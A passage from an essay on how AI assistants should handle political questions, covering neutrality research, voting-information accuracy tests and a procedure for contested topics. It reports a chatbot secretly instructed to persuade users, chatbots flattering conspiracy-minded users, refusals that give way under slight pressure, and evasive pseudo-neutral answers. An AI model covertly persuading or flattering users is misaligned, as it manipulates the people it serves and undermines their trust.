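In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation with a model that was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a dishonest owner might do. They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 people used it normally for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot secretly argued against some users' opinions of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone)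 whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
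| 95% interval | −2 to 4 points | 17 to 25 points |

Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten users in that group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings saw more mentions but were no more persuaded. The hidden campaign also led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it, though they kept using it just as much.

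The study is good evidence that an owner who quietly changes a chatbot's instructions would achieve little on a single issue in two months. It is weaker evidence about owners who also use training. It also doesn't measure what happens when users bring up politics themselves and get an answer that leans one way. An assistant can influence users without anyone intending it to. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Yale study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events subtly shifted readers' opinions, even though the questions were neutral and the summaries were factually accurate.

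### Why reach strengthens the case for restraint

A small effect can matter if one product reaches enough people. Suppose that a share r of voters discuss politics with the same assistant, and that its slant causes a net share s of them to switch from one major candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so

change in the winning margin = 2 × r × s

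If 20% of voters use an AI assistant and it leads 1% of them to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.4 points. These numbers are illustrative, but López Obrador lost Mexico's 2006 presidential election by about half a point.

Unlike a single assistant's biases, biases that vary between election offices mostly cancel out. If each of 2,900 equally large counties tilted its result by a random amount, typically about one point, the national error would be around 0.02 points (1 ÷ √2,900).

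Canvassers and newspaper columnists also try to change votes, and few people object, but their rivals can hear their arguments and answer them. Conversations with an assistant are private, so if it makes the same misleading point to a million people, the other side may never find out. The more people rely on a product, the stronger the reason for it not to volunteer political opinions. A party's own chatbot, which everyone knows to be partisan, needs much less restraint.

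A widely used model also gives its developer power over other people's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if rival campaigns write their material with the same model, its developer could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A developer therefore isn't showing restraint if its model refuses persuasive work for the side the developer likes less.

Openness about a chatbot's instructions seems to help users resist persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The experiment used 60 British policy positions, and one version of the disclosure showed people the chatbot's exact instructions. This gives developers a reason to publish instructions besides letting outsiders check them. Disclosure isn't a complete remedy, since Fisher and colleagues cite evidence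 that biased models can influence people who know about the bias.

### Is a neutral assistant possible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it, for several reasons. Neutrality is based on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some people reject. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is still a view. Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, since intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. There are also technical obstacles. People with opinions write the training text and rate the answers, and a model that is neutral on average may still sometimes give a slanted answer.

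Most of this is also true of election offices. They presuppose that voting is a good way to settle disputes, no polling place is equally convenient for everyone, and nobody can read a clerk's mind. Yet some offices are clearly more neutral than others. The argument refutes any claim to perfect neutrality, but it doesn't show that neutrality is harder for assistants than for election offices. The point about moderates counts against an assistant that always recommends a compromise, but not against one that sets out each side's case without choosing.

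Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality rather than give up on it. They draw on Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

| Applies to | Approximation | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining the question | The user gets no help |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | It can confuse, or hint at a view |
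| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Giving consistent answers across users and comparable topics | It ignores individual needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
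| One system | System transparency | Documenting the system's leanings | Known leanings can still influence people |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers |

A developer can't adopt all eight kinds of neutrality, because uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other. Election offices firmly favour uniformity. Heseltine found that some officials mentioned early voting more often to people who appeared to be Republicans, and this counted as a failure. It could have counted as reflective neutrality if the same officials had favoured apparent Democrats in some other way.

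*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that conflicting measures are worth keeping because each captures something that people mean by neutrality. It compares the problem to algorithmic fairness, where mathematicians have proved that three common measures can't all be satisfied exactly, except in special cases. But researchers who tolerated small departures found plenty of models that came close on all the measures they tested. Similarly, an assistant might do well, if not perfectly, on accuracy, paired prompts and readers' ratings at once. A developer with many measures may advertise only the most flattering one, so it should choose the measures in advance and publish every result.

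### Equal approval as a definition

Another reply is to define neutrality in a way that people can measure. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes "maximum equal approval" for disputes about values. This method first discards any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. It then chooses the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. The first step rules out bland refusals that both sides dislike equally. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the idea, compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

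Stray and colleagues tested it with 7,434 Americans. Participants said where they stood on issues such as gun control, then rated AI answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval over 20 issues for four kinds of answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
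| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Model's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People approved of a balanced answer almost as much as one that agreed with them, which should encourage developers who worry that neutrality will drive users away. There were exceptions, particularly abortion, where the balanced answer lost 26% of conservatives' approval. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

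The study doesn't refute the philosophical argument, since approval measures only perceived neutrality. It also excludes purely factual disputes by design. But it shows that opponents can often accept the same answer, which is most of what an election office hopes for.

### Many assistants with open leanings

Even if neutrality is possible, it may not be the best aim. One alternative is a market of openly partisan assistants. No company would have to define neutrality for everybody, users would know what they were getting, and rival assistants could expose each other's errors. An assistant that admits its leaning is also more honest than one that has the same leaning and denies it. American news once worked this way, with almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics declaring a connection to a party in 1870, according to research Andrew Hall cites in Free Systems' *AI's Political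 Architecture*. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* suggests that assistants are increasingly likely to split along ideological lines anyway.

The main objection to offering rival partisan assistants is that most people would choose one that agrees with them and rarely consult another. Parity bodies work by making rivals look at the same ballots, whereas separate assistants would be more like letting each party count its own supporters' votes. Stray and colleagues prefer one source that everyone trusts to several that hostile groups trust separately. They think the public needs some widely used AI systems that are neutral, but not that every system should be. That seems reasonable, and it leaves room for clearly labeled partisan assistants.

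### An assistant that adopts its user's values

An assistant could work for its user the way a lawyer works for a client. The developer would impose no politics of its own, and every user would get the same loyalty. This matters more as assistants start to act for people, for example by choosing which charities to support, because such decisions have to follow somebody's values, and the user's are the obvious choice.

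Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* warns that a model that infers what its user wants to hear will drift towards agreement. It cites research in which users preferred chatbots that shared their politics, even though these chatbots left them less informed. On reflection, such users might not choose a chatbot that agrees with them, since both Democrats and Republicans in the Model Slant study rated unslanted answers highest.

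The objection is weaker if the assistant takes only priorities from the user and gets its facts from the evidence. Someone who cares most about rents can ask which candidate's plan is more likely to lower them, and a landlord who asks the same question should get the same forecast. The assistant should also tailor its answers only when the user asks, because the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards users' parties without any request. An assistant might also mirror some users more than others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used scripted users who differed only in the political identity they mentioned in small talk, and concluded that an assistant's restraint can depend on which side the user is on.

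### An assistant that argues for what it judges true

The last alternative is to have the assistant work out the best answer and argue for it. Neutrality can produce absurd answers. In 2024, when a user asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, Google's Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Neutrality can also reward dishonesty, because a party that makes more false claims gets more of them treated as one side of a debate. Persuasion, meanwhile, can be good for people. In nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. If assistants come to understand economics better than most voters, it will look increasingly strange for them to hide their conclusions.

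Users can't easily tell a sound conclusion from a bias the model picked up in training, and the model may not be able to either. In the experiments with debaters, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The case for taking a stance is therefore strongest on settled questions, where others can check the evidence and a neutral assistant should give the same answer anyway. It is weakest on questions of value, because knowing more economics doesn't settle how much growth is worth giving up for equality.

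## How should an assistant answer a contested political question?

An assistant should answer the factual parts of a political question as firmly as the evidence allows, and leave the choice between values to the user. Most political questions contain both, so the assistant has to separate them first:

1. Divide the request into parts, and decide whether each part is settled, factual but disputed, or about values.
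2. State settled facts plainly, and mention briefly what settled them.
3. For disputed facts, give the best evidence and its strength, including the size of any effect.
4. For questions of value, present each main position as the people who hold it would.
5. Don't add a verdict that the user hasn't asked for.
6. Swap the parties, and check that the answer would keep the same tone, effort and standard of evidence.

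A demanding test for the fourth step is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011. To pass it, someone has to state an opponent's view so well that readers can't tell them from a real believer. A summary saying that opponents of gun control value guns above children would fail, because no opponent would describe their own view that way.

For the last step, comparing similar claims from each side is better than swapping the names in a question, because a swap can change the correct answer. "Did Biden win in 2020?" and "Did Trump win in 2020?" have different correct answers, for example. A closer match to the claim that the 2020 election was stolen from Trump comes from 2004, when some Democrats argued that fraud in Ohio had cost John Kerry the presidency, although George W. Bush had won the state by about 118,000 votes. An assistant should reject both claims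 equally firmly and be equally polite to the people who ask about them. It can check this quickly before it replies, while its developer runs a thorough check on thousands of test answers.

### Practical voting questions

Questions about when, where and how to vote are easy to classify, because the law settles them. Assistants still got many of them wrong before the 2026 midterms.

States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries basic questions, such as when the primary was. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a harder test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. The researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states and compared the answers with full reference answers from official sources. They picked the states partly because their rules had recently changed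 or were in dispute.

*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises NPR's report on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, asked four chatbots about the news more broadly. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Lawrence Norden, a researcher at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. He explains that the center presented chatbots with false claims about elections.

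| Questions | Date in 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic voter questions, three states | January–February | No factual errors, but many incomplete answers | States United |
| Ordinary voter questions, ten states, in English | June | 12% inaccurate or outdated, another 16% incomplete | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| How, when and where to vote | October | 13.9% inaccurate or outdated, with 5.9% likely to mislead a voter | Bot Mutiny |
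| Elections as a news topic | Published in May | Nearly 36% with at least one factual error | Bloomberg Government |
| False claims about election fraud | February–August | A third with a factual error, but no chatbot accepted a false claim | Hendrix |

Averaging these rates or reading them as a trend would be a mistake because the questions have little in common. States United asked questions that could be answered from a state's home page, and the same researchers had found errors in 7% to 8% of answers a few months earlier. The 36% comes from the election questions in a test about the news, so it isn't an estimate of how often assistants give voters a wrong deadline.

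Accuracy varied widely between assistants. In June, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. In the October test, about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that the researchers had reached Claude partly through a programming interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared those answers with the website's and found them similar. Every model in the June test did worse in Spanish, where 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English.

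Many of the errors were outdated rules. Until 2024, absentee voters in Minnesota needed a witness who was a notary or a registered voter in the state. Any adult citizen can now be the witness, but models often gave the earlier requirement. Answers also varied with how the question was asked. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but checks the signature if they forget. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about the digits directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained what happens if a voter leaves them out.

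Answers that cited no sources were complete only about a third of the time, probably because the model had not searched the web. Anthropic reported in April that two of its models ran a search for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. That leaves 8% and 5% without a search, and an assistant should never give a voting deadline from memory.

### When to send people to the election office

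An assistant should point people to their election office whenever the answer depends on records it can't see or rules that may have changed. The clearest cases are a voter's own polling place, registration and mail ballot. The assistant should do the same for deadlines and identification requirements, because a mistake can make someone lose their vote. As States United points out, the office that publishes a deadline also administers it, so changes appear there first.

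An assistant should answer a voter's question and also link to the state election website. In early 2026, ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 34% of its answers to other questions. Google's AI search had mentioned the official state site in 56% of its summaries, but in February it began to respond to many election questions with only a list of about ten links and no text to explain which of them a voter should trust.

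When people ask Claude about voting, Anthropic shows them a banner for TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The banner is separate from the generated text, so it still helps when the text is wrong. Official sites can also be out of date, and election officials could reduce errors by removing old pages that search tools still find.

The election office can't help with the merits of a policy, so referring a tax question there would just be a polite refusal. Assistants can do better. In an experiment by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, people who used a chatbot called BallotBot answered in-depth questions about ballot measures 18% more accurately than those with only the traditional voter guide.

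### Two questions of fact

As recently as 2024, some assistants failed when asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* mentions a Washington Post test in which Amazon's Alexa could not correctly name the winner. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports another test, in which Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia "a complex political issue" and left out that several official reviews had upheld the result. That reply treats a settled question as an open one, even though it may look neutral.

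An assistant should first say that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election by 306 electoral votes to 232. It can then explain how we know. Every state certified its result, and Georgia counted its roughly five million ballots by hand and confirmed Biden's win there. Trump and his allies lost nearly all of their more than 60 lawsuits. If the user still has doubts, the assistant should ask which claim worries them and address that one. It can add that many Republicans reject the result, but it should present this as a fact about public opinion rather than as a counterargument.

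Assistants now handle the main point well. The Brennan Center's researchers posed as people who sympathised with conspiracy theories and repeatedly challenged the replies, and no chatbot gave in. But supporting details were less reliable. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Claude correctly rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A sceptical user who spots the error has a reason to doubt the rest, so it is better to include a few checked facts than many that are merely plausible.

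Norden also noticed that chatbots often praised such users for their patriotism, which he thinks is more persuasive than bluntly correcting them. It seems fair to acknowledge that someone wants honest elections, but calling them a patriot is flattery. It would also be biased if Democrats who doubted the 2004 result in Ohio didn't get the same compliment.

If a user asks whether voter identification laws lower turnout, reporting only that critics say yes and supporters say no would be a weak answer, because the user would learn nothing new. Citing only the 2017 study that found large effects on minority voters would be worse, because that result did not hold up when the data were reanalyzed.

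The assistant should begin with the best current estimate: on average, strict identification laws have had little or no effect on turnout. The main evidence is the nationwide study by Cantoni and Pons. It should then mention that a small group may still lose out. Justin Grimmer and Jesse Yoder (2022) studied North Carolina, which required photo identification in its 2016 primary but not in that year's general election, because a court had suspended the law. About 3% of voters lacked identification. The law reduced their turnout in the general election by 2.6 percentage points relative to other voters, even though nobody needed identification by then. The effect on total turnout was therefore about

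0.03 × 2.6 = 0.08 points

The two findings are compatible because a national study could easily miss an effect that small. In a state with nearly seven million registered voters, that effect amounts to roughly 5,000 people. The user needs both numbers, because each side tends to quote only the one that suits it.

The assistant should also explain what the evidence doesn't cover. Turnout figures don't measure how hard it was for people to get identification, and they don't show what happens when a state requires proof of citizenship to register to vote. Kansas required this from 2013 and blocked about 31,000 applicants, roughly one in eight, before a federal court struck down the rule in 2018.

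### Two questions of value

Facts about turnout matter to the question of whether voters should have to show photo identification, but they don't decide it. An assistant that answered "no, because these laws suppress votes" would be giving a verdict based on a weak factual claim. Recommending free identification for everyone as a sensible compromise would also be a verdict, even though it sounds moderate.

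Supporters of voter ID laws would say that people show identification for much less important things, that an illegal vote cancels a legal one, and that impersonation is hard to detect if nobody checks. They could add that about four in five Americans agree with them. Opponents would say that voting is a right, that citizens shouldn't lose it because they lack an ID, and that the people without one are disproportionately poor, old or Black. They could cite law professor Justin Levitt, who found only 31 credible incidents of impersonation among more than a billion ballots cast between 2000 and 2014.

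The assistant should also give each side the evidence it would prefer to leave out. It should tell opponents of strict voter ID laws that the effect on turnout is small, and tell supporters that Cantoni and Pons also found no detectable effect on fraud or on how much fraud people believed there was. The two sides may still disagree about how many eligible voters it is acceptable to keep away for a given amount of security, and about whether principle matters more than either of these. The assistant can describe that disagreement without trying to settle it.

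If the user wants to go further, the assistant can help them examine their own view. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a tool for discussing ballot measures. One mode presents strong arguments against the user's position, and another asks which values lie behind that position and what would change their mind. This is a promising way to be useful without taking sides, though the researchers are still testing whether it helps voters.

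Even when a user asks what it thinks about abortion, an assistant should usually decline to say. A county clerk would decline for the same reason, because each serves people on both sides and people would give its opinion more weight than it deserves. The assistant can decline in one sentence. A paragraph about being a language model wastes the user's time, and a lecture about how sensitive the subject is would be worse.

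The rest of the answer should help the user understand the disagreement over abortion. People disagree about when a developing human acquires the moral status of a person, and about whether a woman may refuse to sustain it even if it has that status. They also disagree about how far the law should enforce either view. Someone can personally oppose abortion and also oppose banning it, so an answer that describes only two camps leaves such people out. If the user asks what the law is in their state, the assistant should look it up, because that is a question of fact.

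Some users will dislike this, as Stray and colleagues found, but taking a side would put off the people on the other one.

### A recommendation and an essay

NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races, posing as three voters: a liberal who cared about abortion rights, a conservative who opposed gun regulation, and an independent worried about the cost of living. All five at first declined to recommend anyone. NPR then told them the user was in a hurry. According to Bot Mutiny, within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave a list to the independent.

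The independent may have got no list because they named a priority, the cost of living, rather than a position. When someone opposes gun regulation, an assistant can easily look up which candidates agree. But every candidate claims to want a lower cost of living, so to name one, the assistant would have to decide whose economic policy works best or guess the voter's party. It was reasonable to do neither, but the independent got less help than the other voters.

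All three voters should get the same kind of answer. On the cost of living, the assistant could describe what each candidate has done or promised about rents, taxes and energy bills, what the evidence suggests about those policies, and how much power the office has over them. A state comptroller, for instance, can't do much about rents. The voter can then choose. If a user has stated a position, the assistant can say which candidates share it, since that is a matter of record, but it should also describe the other candidates' positions and remind the user that this is only one issue.

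Tim Chambers, who worked on the October study, calls a refusal that users can overcome with slight pressure a "leaky refusal". Such refusals are ineffective, and they are also unfair because persistent users get answers that others don't. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time". NPR tried only a few prompts in one state, and OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response. Few voters will push this hard, but a voter could easily mention being in a hurry.

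If a user asks for an essay arguing that the state should end voting by mail, the assistant should write a good one, without a rebuttal in every paragraph. The essay can stress the strongest points, for example that mail ballots are rejected more often and that someone is more likely to pressure a voter at home. It shouldn't invent cases of fraud. In a short note outside the essay, the assistant can say that the essay presents one side and offer to write the other.

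Users sometimes ask for an essay that depends on a false claim. If a user wants an essay proving that Trump won in 2020, the assistant can offer to write the best honest argument on a related point, which is probably that some officials changed voting rules that year when only legislatures should have. The equivalent request from the other side would be for an essay proving that Brian Kemp stole the 2018 election for governor of Georgia from Stacey Abrams. The evidence doesn't support that claim either, but the assistant can offer a good essay on why Kemp shouldn't have overseen an election in which he was a candidate. The assistant should be equally willing to help both users and write equally good essays for them.

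### An incumbent against a newcomer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare a senator with her challenger, who has never held office. A table with the same rows for both candidates, such as votes cast, laws passed and committee posts, treats them equally in one sense but can put either one at a disadvantage. The challenger's column will be almost empty, so a reader may conclude that the challenger has nothing to offer. The table can also hurt the senator, because every senator has cast some unpopular votes and a newcomer has only made promises.

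In the West Virginia Senate race, ChatGPT wrote little about the challenger, which was better than guessing, but an assistant can do more. It can compare the candidates in a table with rows that apply to both, such as their stated positions on the main issues, relevant work in or out of politics, and the groups that fund them. It can separate what each candidate has done from what they have promised. When it can't find a position, it should write that it searched and found no public statement, since a blank space may suggest that the candidate doesn't care about the issue. The table can then include the senator's voting record in a separate section, with a note that the challenger has had no chance to build one.

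Some election authorities, such as Washington State's, publish a pamphlet in which the candidates for an office write their own statements within the same word limit, so a newcomer gets as much space as the incumbent. The statements are self-serving, but equally so for both candidates, and an assistant could look for them first.

The information available to an assistant covers some candidates better than others. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit more vocal candidates, and that a checked database would ideally replace the open web. In States United's test, 89% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out at least one declared candidate. Most of the problems were in Arizona, where candidates were still filing, so a test closer to the election might have had better results.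 An assistant should get the list of candidates from the election office before comparing them.

An assistant should take the same care with criticism. The October study found that when researchers asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate, chatbots tended to rely on less trustworthy websites. If more people have written attacks on the incumbent, a comparison that draws on them will be harsher on the incumbent for reasons unrelated to the incumbent's conduct. The assistant should apply the same sourcing standard to both candidates, even if that leaves it with less to report.

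An assistant that has compared an incumbent with a challenger can check its answer by imagining that the incumbent belongs to the other party. If it would then have called the challenger "untested" instead of "a fresh voice", it should change the wording.

### The problem of false balance

Journalists have for decades given two sides equal space even when the evidence is lopsided, which can mislead people. Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although climate scientists had largely agreed by then that humans contribute.

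Reporting how many experts are on each side doesn't fully solve the problem. Derek Koehler (2016) showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at telling the issues on which economists agreed from those on which they were divided, apparently because the vivid comments influenced them more than the numbers did.

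On a factual question, an assistant should therefore give a minority view less space than the main finding. It can state the finding, say how strong the evidence is, and mention serious dissent in proportion. Equal space is appropriate for the part of the question that concerns values, where a majority of experts has no special authority.

An assistant that has learned to avoid false balance may make the opposite mistake and treat the majority view among experts as settled when the evidence is thin. It can avoid both mistakes more reliably by saying how strong the evidence is than by following a rule about how many sides to include.

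### When reticence becomes evasion

Users often suspect that an assistant that won't give its opinion is dodging the question, and sometimes they are right. A fair test is whether the user knows more at the end than at the start. Someone who asks about voter identification can learn a lot without hearing the assistant's opinion if the answer gives the size of the effect, the best argument on each side and the exact point of disagreement.

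An assistant should also not use neutrality as an excuse to avoid questions that only sound political. If a user asks which of two studies of voter identification is better, the assistant should choose one and explain why, because this is a judgement about research methods. It should also answer when a user asks whether a politician's statement is accurate. A clerk who won't discuss a tax measure will still tell a voter that a leaflet gives the wrong election date.

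Some assistants hedge more than they need to. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models leading questions in English based on false or misleading claims, and 91% of the answers refuted the claim. Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers 22% of the time and Gemini 18%, and no other model exceeded 4%. All six did better on specific past allegations than on general worries, such as the security of voting machines.

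But hedging can be reasonable. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's mail ballots) in North Carolina. In 2018, an operative working for the Republican candidate in the state's Ninth Congressional District ran an illegal absentee-ballot operation, and the state election board ordered a new election. A flat denial that ballot harvesting happens in North Carolina would therefore be false. Depending on the question's exact wording, some of the ambiguous answers may have been better than a refutation.

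### Who decides that a question is settled?

The rest of the procedure depends on how the first step classifies the question, and people who dislike an answer will dispute that classification. A user who believes the 2020 election was stolen will not be reassured to hear that an AI company considers the question settled.

Election law has a good way to settle questions about who won. Local officials check the totals, and a named person or board certifies them by a fixed deadline. A losing candidate can seek a recount or go to court, but has to bring evidence, not just suspicion, and appeals eventually run out. In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines. The state's Supreme Court ordered them to certify it, and they did so by two votes to one.

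A developer could copy much of this. It could name the reviewers who decide which disputed claims its assistant treats as settled, and publish each decision with the date, the reasons, and what new evidence would reopen the question. It could also let outsiders appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision. Whenever the reviewers add a claim to the list of settled ones, they should look for equivalent claims from the other party. If all the false claims on the list come from one party, the list may still be right, because parties don't make equal numbers of false claims, but the reviewers should check it again.

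The election model has limits even for elections, because certification determines who takes office but officials can certify a false count. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing results from individual polling stations. The opposition posted tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about two-thirds of the vote. The country's highest court still upheld Maduro's victory. An assistant should report that the authorities declared Maduro the winner and that the best evidence shows he lost. Kenya's 2022 result deserved more trust because outsiders could add up the forms themselves.

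An assistant shouldn't present every dismissed election lawsuit as a finding that no fraud occurred. Judges often dismiss a case without examining the evidence because the plaintiff has no right to sue or has sued too late, and some of the 2020 lawsuits ended this way. Georgia's hand count is therefore better evidence about who won there than the number of cases Trump lost.

Official sources can become unreliable. Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links in the chatbots' answers led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. He didn't know what chatbots would do if agencies they had learned to rely on began to publish false information about elections. An assistant can partly address this by checking which body is responsible for the fact. States run American elections, so a federal agency's statement about Michigan's count is weaker evidence than the count itself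 and the paper ballots behind it.

Nobody certifies the answer to most political questions, such as the effect of a minimum wage, and economists have no deadline for agreeing on one. A company that tries to settle such a question itself may do so too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus that causes COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, as scientists and the US government called for a proper investigation into whether the virus had come from a laboratory. Nobody had proved that it had, but Facebook had treated an open question as settled.

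When reviewers can't agree whether a question is settled, an assistant should treat it as disputed and describe the evidence. This does little harm if one side's evidence is much stronger, since an honest description will make that clear. But reviewers who want to reopen a settled question should have to produce evidence, as a candidate who contests an election does. Otherwise a party could turn any settled question into a disputed one just by refusing to accept the answer.
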